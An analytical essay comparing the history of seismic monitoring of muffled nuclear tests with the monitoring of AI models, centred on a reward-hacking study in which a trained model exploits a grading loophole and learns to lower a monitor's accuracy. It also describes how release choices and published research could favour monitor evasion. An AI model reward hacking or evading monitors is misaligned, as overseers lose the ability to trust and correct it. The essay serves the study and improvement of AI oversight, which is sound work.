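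Developers can estimate how often investigators would find a behaviour that a model is hiding. They train test models to hide a known behaviour, then give them to investigators who do not know what it is. These models may hide it less skilfully, or in different ways, than a model that learned concealment by accident. Seismologists have no comparable way to measure how often they would recognise a muffled nuclear test, because the treaty prohibits the experiment.

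A company that investigates its own model also has an interest in the result. Outside investigators could reduce this problem if they chose the reruns themselves and had access to the original logs. They would then be more like the Americans in Kazakhstan in 1988, who could compare the other side's account with their own measurement.

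## Whether the monitor or the evader improves faster

A detector's error rate can change as the monitor and the evader learn. In 1958 the people who would have to monitor a test ban had learned very little, because they had recordings of only one contained underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. According to Richards and Zavales, only a few tens of institutions worked on seismology at the time, and they kept their records on paper and rarely showed them to outsiders. No single instrument could record both strong and weak waves. Western delegates in Geneva estimated that existing stations could detect and identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 20 kilotons or more, 50 percent at 5 kilotons or more, and only 5 percent at 1 kiloton or more.

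Brown and Latter thought it would take 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events down to one kiloton, but nobody built them. The modern treaty network has 170 planned seismic stations and identifies smaller explosions than the 650-station network would have.

### How seismic monitoring improved

Increased funding made an early difference to seismic monitoring. Seismology in the United States had been getting about $0.7 million a year in national support. In March 1959 the Berkner panel recommended spending about $18 million a year, and the government did so, a roughly 25-fold increase.

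The panel also wanted 100 seismometers in each array instead of 10. An array is a cluster of seismometers whose recordings analysts shift in time and add together, so that waves from one direction reinforce each other and the noise partly cancels. If the noise at each seismometer is independent, N of them improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √N. Going from 10 to 100 would then improve it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, which is equivalent to half a magnitude unit. Real gains are smaller because neighbouring seismometers pick up some of the same noise. Researchers soon found that putting seismometers in deep boreholes worked better, improving the ratio five to ten times.

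Some of the money paid for the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, which grew to about 125 stations recording continuously in a single format. Its recordings were good enough for seismologists to routinely compare surface waves with body waves for events of magnitude 4.5 or more anywhere in the world. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

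The next big change was a new kind of seismic array, developed in Norway. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, the United States had paid for an array there, finished in 1970, with 132 short-period seismometers spread over an area 110 km across. After the American agency behind it announced cuts in 1976, NORSAR's staff and American colleagues designed a much smaller array to record high-frequency waves from events up to 3,000 km away. It opened in 1985 and became the model for arrays in many other countries. It was also better suited to catching evaders, because muffling an explosion weakens high-frequency waves the least.

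The table gives the monitors' abilities at four dates, using figures from Richards and Zavales and, for 2026, from the CTBTO.

| Date | Stations | Ability | Unmuffled explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Those already in place | Identify 90% of events | 20 kilotons |
| Late 1960s | About 125 standard stations | Identify events of magnitude 4.5 | 1.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan, 5 in Nevada |
| 1994 | A design with about 50 stations | Detect events of magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America | 30 to 100 tons in hard rock |
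| 2026 | 307 certified facilities of all kinds | Identify explosions worldwide | About 500 tons |

The 1994 and 2026 figures differ because the first is for detecting explosions in well-covered regions and the second is for identifying them anywhere, not because monitoring got worse. The smallest explosion that could be identified fell from 20 kilotons in 1958 to half a kiloton in 2026, a factor of 40. On average, it halved about every 13 years, although much of the progress came in the first decade.

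Richards and Zavales say that seismologists improved most while monitoring the underground tests that followed the 1963 treaty, which countries mostly did not try to hide. Each test was a new labelled example, so the failure to ban underground testing gave the monitors the data they had lacked in Geneva.

### Why evasion did not keep pace

Over the same period, testers learned much less about muffling. *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing*, an appendix to the National Academies' 2012 report, lists only the United States and Russia as countries known to have carried out muffled tests. If the American accusation about 2020 is correct, China is a third. The appendix also notes that detection had improved greatly over the previous ten years, while computer models of muffling and experiments with chemical explosives had produced relatively little new knowledge.

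One reason is that a full trial of an evasion method is itself a forbidden act that the monitor may detect. If an evader needs five trials to get its method right and each has a 30 percent chance of being detected, the chance of finishing all five undetected is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

The evader also learns little from trials that draw no response, because it can't tell whether the monitor missed the test or kept quiet. The Soviet Union's first underground test, in 1961, was met with near-silence even though it had been detected. Analysts with better methods can also search old recordings later. Kitov searched the records of 22 June 2020 again almost six years later, looking for events that the first analysis might have missed. According to the National Research Council, one question an evader must answer is whether it can make a test small enough to allow for future advances in detection.

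But the most important reason may be that hardly anyone needed to hide their tests. Until 1996 the main nuclear powers could legally test underground. Even the United States, which worried constantly about muffling, gave little priority to experiments on it. Seismic monitoring therefore improved mostly against countries that were not trying to evade it, so its record is only weak evidence of how well it would have worked against a determined evader. The record would also leave out any state that had succeeded in hiding its tests.

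### Project Dribble

Project Dribble, the American attempt to study muffling, shows how slow such work can be even without secrecy. It was meant to set off six explosions, some packed into the ground and others muffled. It stopped for lack of funds after some exploratory drilling and resumed in September 1962. By 1965 it had spent more than the $3.2 million budgeted for a 100-ton cavity but had not started building it.

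The muffled test, Sterling, instead used the hole left by the Salmon explosion. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site* (2022) dates Salmon to 22 October 1964. Sterling did not follow until December 1966, more than four years after the project resumed. Burke's *Southern Devices* (2010) attributes many of the difficulties to technical problems and the weather.

Salmon raised the ground above it by about 10 cm and made at least one house uninhabitable. People as far away as Hattiesburg, about 34 km from the site, asked the government to pay for cracked plaster. People nearby hardly noticed Sterling, because it was set off in the cavity that Salmon, an explosion 14 times as large, had made. A state that prepared a cavity this way would alert the monitor before the secret test took place.

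After each test, crews drilled back into the cavity to collect data. A secret tester would want the same data but could not get it without additional visible work. In 1969 and 1970, researchers set off two explosions of methane and oxygen in the same cavity, each equivalent to about 315 tons of TNT, to test whether chemical explosions could substitute for nuclear ones. After these tests, the United States still had only one measured muffling factor for a nearly fully muffled nuclear test.

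In the 1980s, Soviet engineers set off 15 nuclear explosions near Astrakhan to make storage cavities in salt for a gas field. The National Research Council reports that most, and perhaps all, of the cavities closed completely within several years. The engineers could learn this because they worked openly and could go back to check.

### What decides the race

Four conditions largely explain why the monitors of nuclear tests did better than the evaders: how much the evader must spend or risk on each attempt, whether the evader finds out if it worked, how much the evader knows about the detector, and whether the monitor benefits from the same advances. For an AI model, these conditions depend on whether the model is still in training. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model in response to scores. Once the model is in use, its developer usually leaves it unchanged until the next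 version.

| Condition | State hiding a test | AI model training against a monitor | AI model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trial | Years of work and a risk of exposure | A tiny amount of computing | Little, until the developer responds |
| Feedback on success | Rare and ambiguous | A score for each attempt | Usually none that changes the model |
| Knowledge of the detector | Partial | Indirect, through the scores | Possibly from published research |
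| Monitor gains from the same advances | Only a little | Yes, if the developer upgrades it | Yes, if the developer upgrades it |

An evader can get far more trials against an AI monitor than against seismic monitoring. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it earn a high score without solving them. The model lost points when a monitor flagged its answers. One training run had 400 steps with 256 answers each, or 102,400 scored attempts, compared with the three muffled nuclear tests in the debate about decoupling.

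The study found that a model trained against a monitor can learn to lower that monitor's accuracy, even if the monitor was highly accurate beforehand. Its scoring shows why a loss of accuracy matters so much. Cheating earned 3.5 points and an alarm took away 3. Honest attempts earned an average of 1.55 points before any false alarms, because the model solved only about 35 percent of the problems. If the monitor is right 90 percent of the time about both kinds of answer, then

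- cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average;
- honest work earns 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

If the monitor's accuracy falls to 70 percent, cheating earns 1.4 points and honest work 0.65. The penalty that discouraged cheating at the start of training no longer does, and false alarms make honest work less attractive.

Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors that made mistakes at random. Those with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had started out at least as accurate. Random mistakes have no pattern that a model could learn. A developer choosing between monitors therefore needs to know how well each one's accuracy holds up during training, which a test beforehand may not show.

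### What an evader can read

A state knows only part of how other states monitor it. But AI researchers publish much of their work on monitors, and the text that companies train models on may include it. A model might therefore learn a good deal about how monitors work before anyone monitors it.

An evader who has read about a monitor may still be unable to beat it. Publication also lets other researchers find and repair the monitor's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues released their training problems and code for others to study. A company can still reasonably keep some details private, such as the exact threshold and test cases of a monitor in use.

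### Improvements that both sides share

Better seismometers don't help a state dig a cavity. Monitors can also carry out the evader's method openly. *Explosive evidence* (Arena, 2025) describes a series of seven experiments in Nevada, including the detonation of 16.3 metric tons of chemical explosive on 18 October 2023. Researchers already use data from that explosion to check their detection algorithms. Some of what they publish could also help an evader, who would still have to dig the cavity.

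Advances in computing help the monitor and the evader more evenly, since they improve both the analysis of recordings and the simulation of explosions. The CTBTO's conference session *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and High-Performance Computing* (2025) discussed how such tools could support the treaty organisation's work.

Nearly every advance in AI can help both sides, because a company that builds a more capable model can also use it as a more capable monitor. Wong and colleagues trained models against four language-model monitors that had similar accuracy at the start. The more capable monitors tended to lose less accuracy as training went on. By the end, models trained against the most capable monitor, GLM 5.1, properly solved 19.4 percent of problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained against Qwen3 235B. This supports the hope that monitors will improve along with the models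 they watch, though the researchers want to test more monitors before relying on the result.

This may work less well in practice, because Qwen3 235B is nearly 60 times as large as the model it monitored. A company can monitor its small models with much larger ones, but it has only equal or weaker models to monitor its most capable one. More accurate models also tend to make more of the same mistakes as each other, so an equally capable monitor may have the same blind spots.

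### What the developer controls

Unlike a treaty inspector, an AI developer decides what the watched party learns from. The developer can leave the monitor out of training and use it only to check the finished model, so the model gets no direct feedback from its training scores about what the monitor catches.

With this restraint, the model may still learn to cheat. When Wong and colleagues trained the model on hard problems without a monitor, it ended up cheating in every run. On easier problems it did so in 60 percent of runs, probably because it could earn points honestly more often. If developers have found the loophole, closing it is better still, because this removes the reward for cheating without teaching the model anything about the monitor.

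The monitor can also influence models indirectly, through the developer's choice of which version to release. Suppose two versions of a model each attempt 100 violations in testing, and the monitor catches 90 by one and 60 by the other. If the developer releases the version with fewer alarms, it releases the one with 40 undetected violations instead of the one with 10. Repeating this choice over many versions would favour evasion even if no model ever trained against the monitor. To avoid this, the developer needs another way to count violations, such as planted cases where it already knows whether a violation occurred.

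Keeping a second monitor in reserve gives only limited protection. In three of the study's runs, the accuracy of the monitor used in training fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other monitors not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same models' answers. All four were language models reading the same text, so a reserve monitor should probably use a different kind of evidence.

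Access to the model's internals provides one such kind, and exact reruns can make it more useful. Wong and colleagues took three training runs in which the model had learned to cheat, and fitted a detector to its activations. They then repeated the same runs with the detector in place. Cheating never took hold, and they found no sign that the model had learned to evade the detector. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training examples, the detector still suppressed cheating, but the model learned some evasion.

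Even a small change in the run therefore weakened the advantage, and the researchers think repeating runs this way is probably too expensive for most commercial training. Their best designs did much better than simple ones in two other settings, medical advice and biography writing, but no method fully prevented cheating without hurting the model's performance. They also studied only one small model, which did not reason in writing. A larger model might evade monitors more skilfully, but its developer would have more resources to respond.

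### Measurements that would settle the question

Results like AISI's suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor, but to interpret them, researchers need to separate changes in the models from changes in the monitors. The simplest way is to test every monitor on every model, with the same tasks and false alarm rate. The miss rates in this table are invented.

| Monitor | Older model | Newer model |
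|---|---|---|
| Older monitor | 10% | 30% |
| Newer monitor | 4% | 12% |

The fairest comparison is between monitors and models in use at the same time. The older monitor missed 10 percent of the older model's violations, and the newer monitor misses 12 percent of the newer model's, so monitors now miss a slightly larger share of violations even though they have become much better. The older monitor's results alone would exaggerate the decline, since its miss rate tripled, while the older model's results alone would suggest that monitoring was improving quickly.

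Developers would need to publish such tables for several generations of models. They should include kinds of violations they did not use to build the monitor, and report results for models told to evade the monitor separately from results for models given ordinary work. They should also report how much computing the monitor used, because a monitor whose cost must rise tenfold each year to keep up will eventually become too expensive to run.

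Speed also matters, because a monitor that adapts faster than the evader can, in effect, respond after the evader has moved. A developer could record the miss rate on the day a new model is ready, then again after each month of work on the monitor. If the miss rate returns to its earlier level in two months and new models arrive every six, the monitor is keeping up. The model may still do harm in those two months unless the developer delays its release. If the miss rate takes eight months to recover, the monitor falls further behind with every model.

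For nuclear tests, the equivalent data would be the smallest explosion a network can identify and the largest muffling factor anyone has achieved, both by year. There are many measurements of the smallest identifiable explosion but hardly any of the muffling factor since 1976. The experiments in Nevada could add some, at least for chemical explosions.

Even good data can mislead if they cover only a few years. A forecaster in 1959 who relied on the latest American results would have concluded that monitoring was getting harder, because those results had just lowered estimates of what the Geneva network could do. Only a few years later, the comparison of surface and body waves changed the outlook. A new method could do the same for AI monitors, but a developer cannot count on finding one before it releases its next model.
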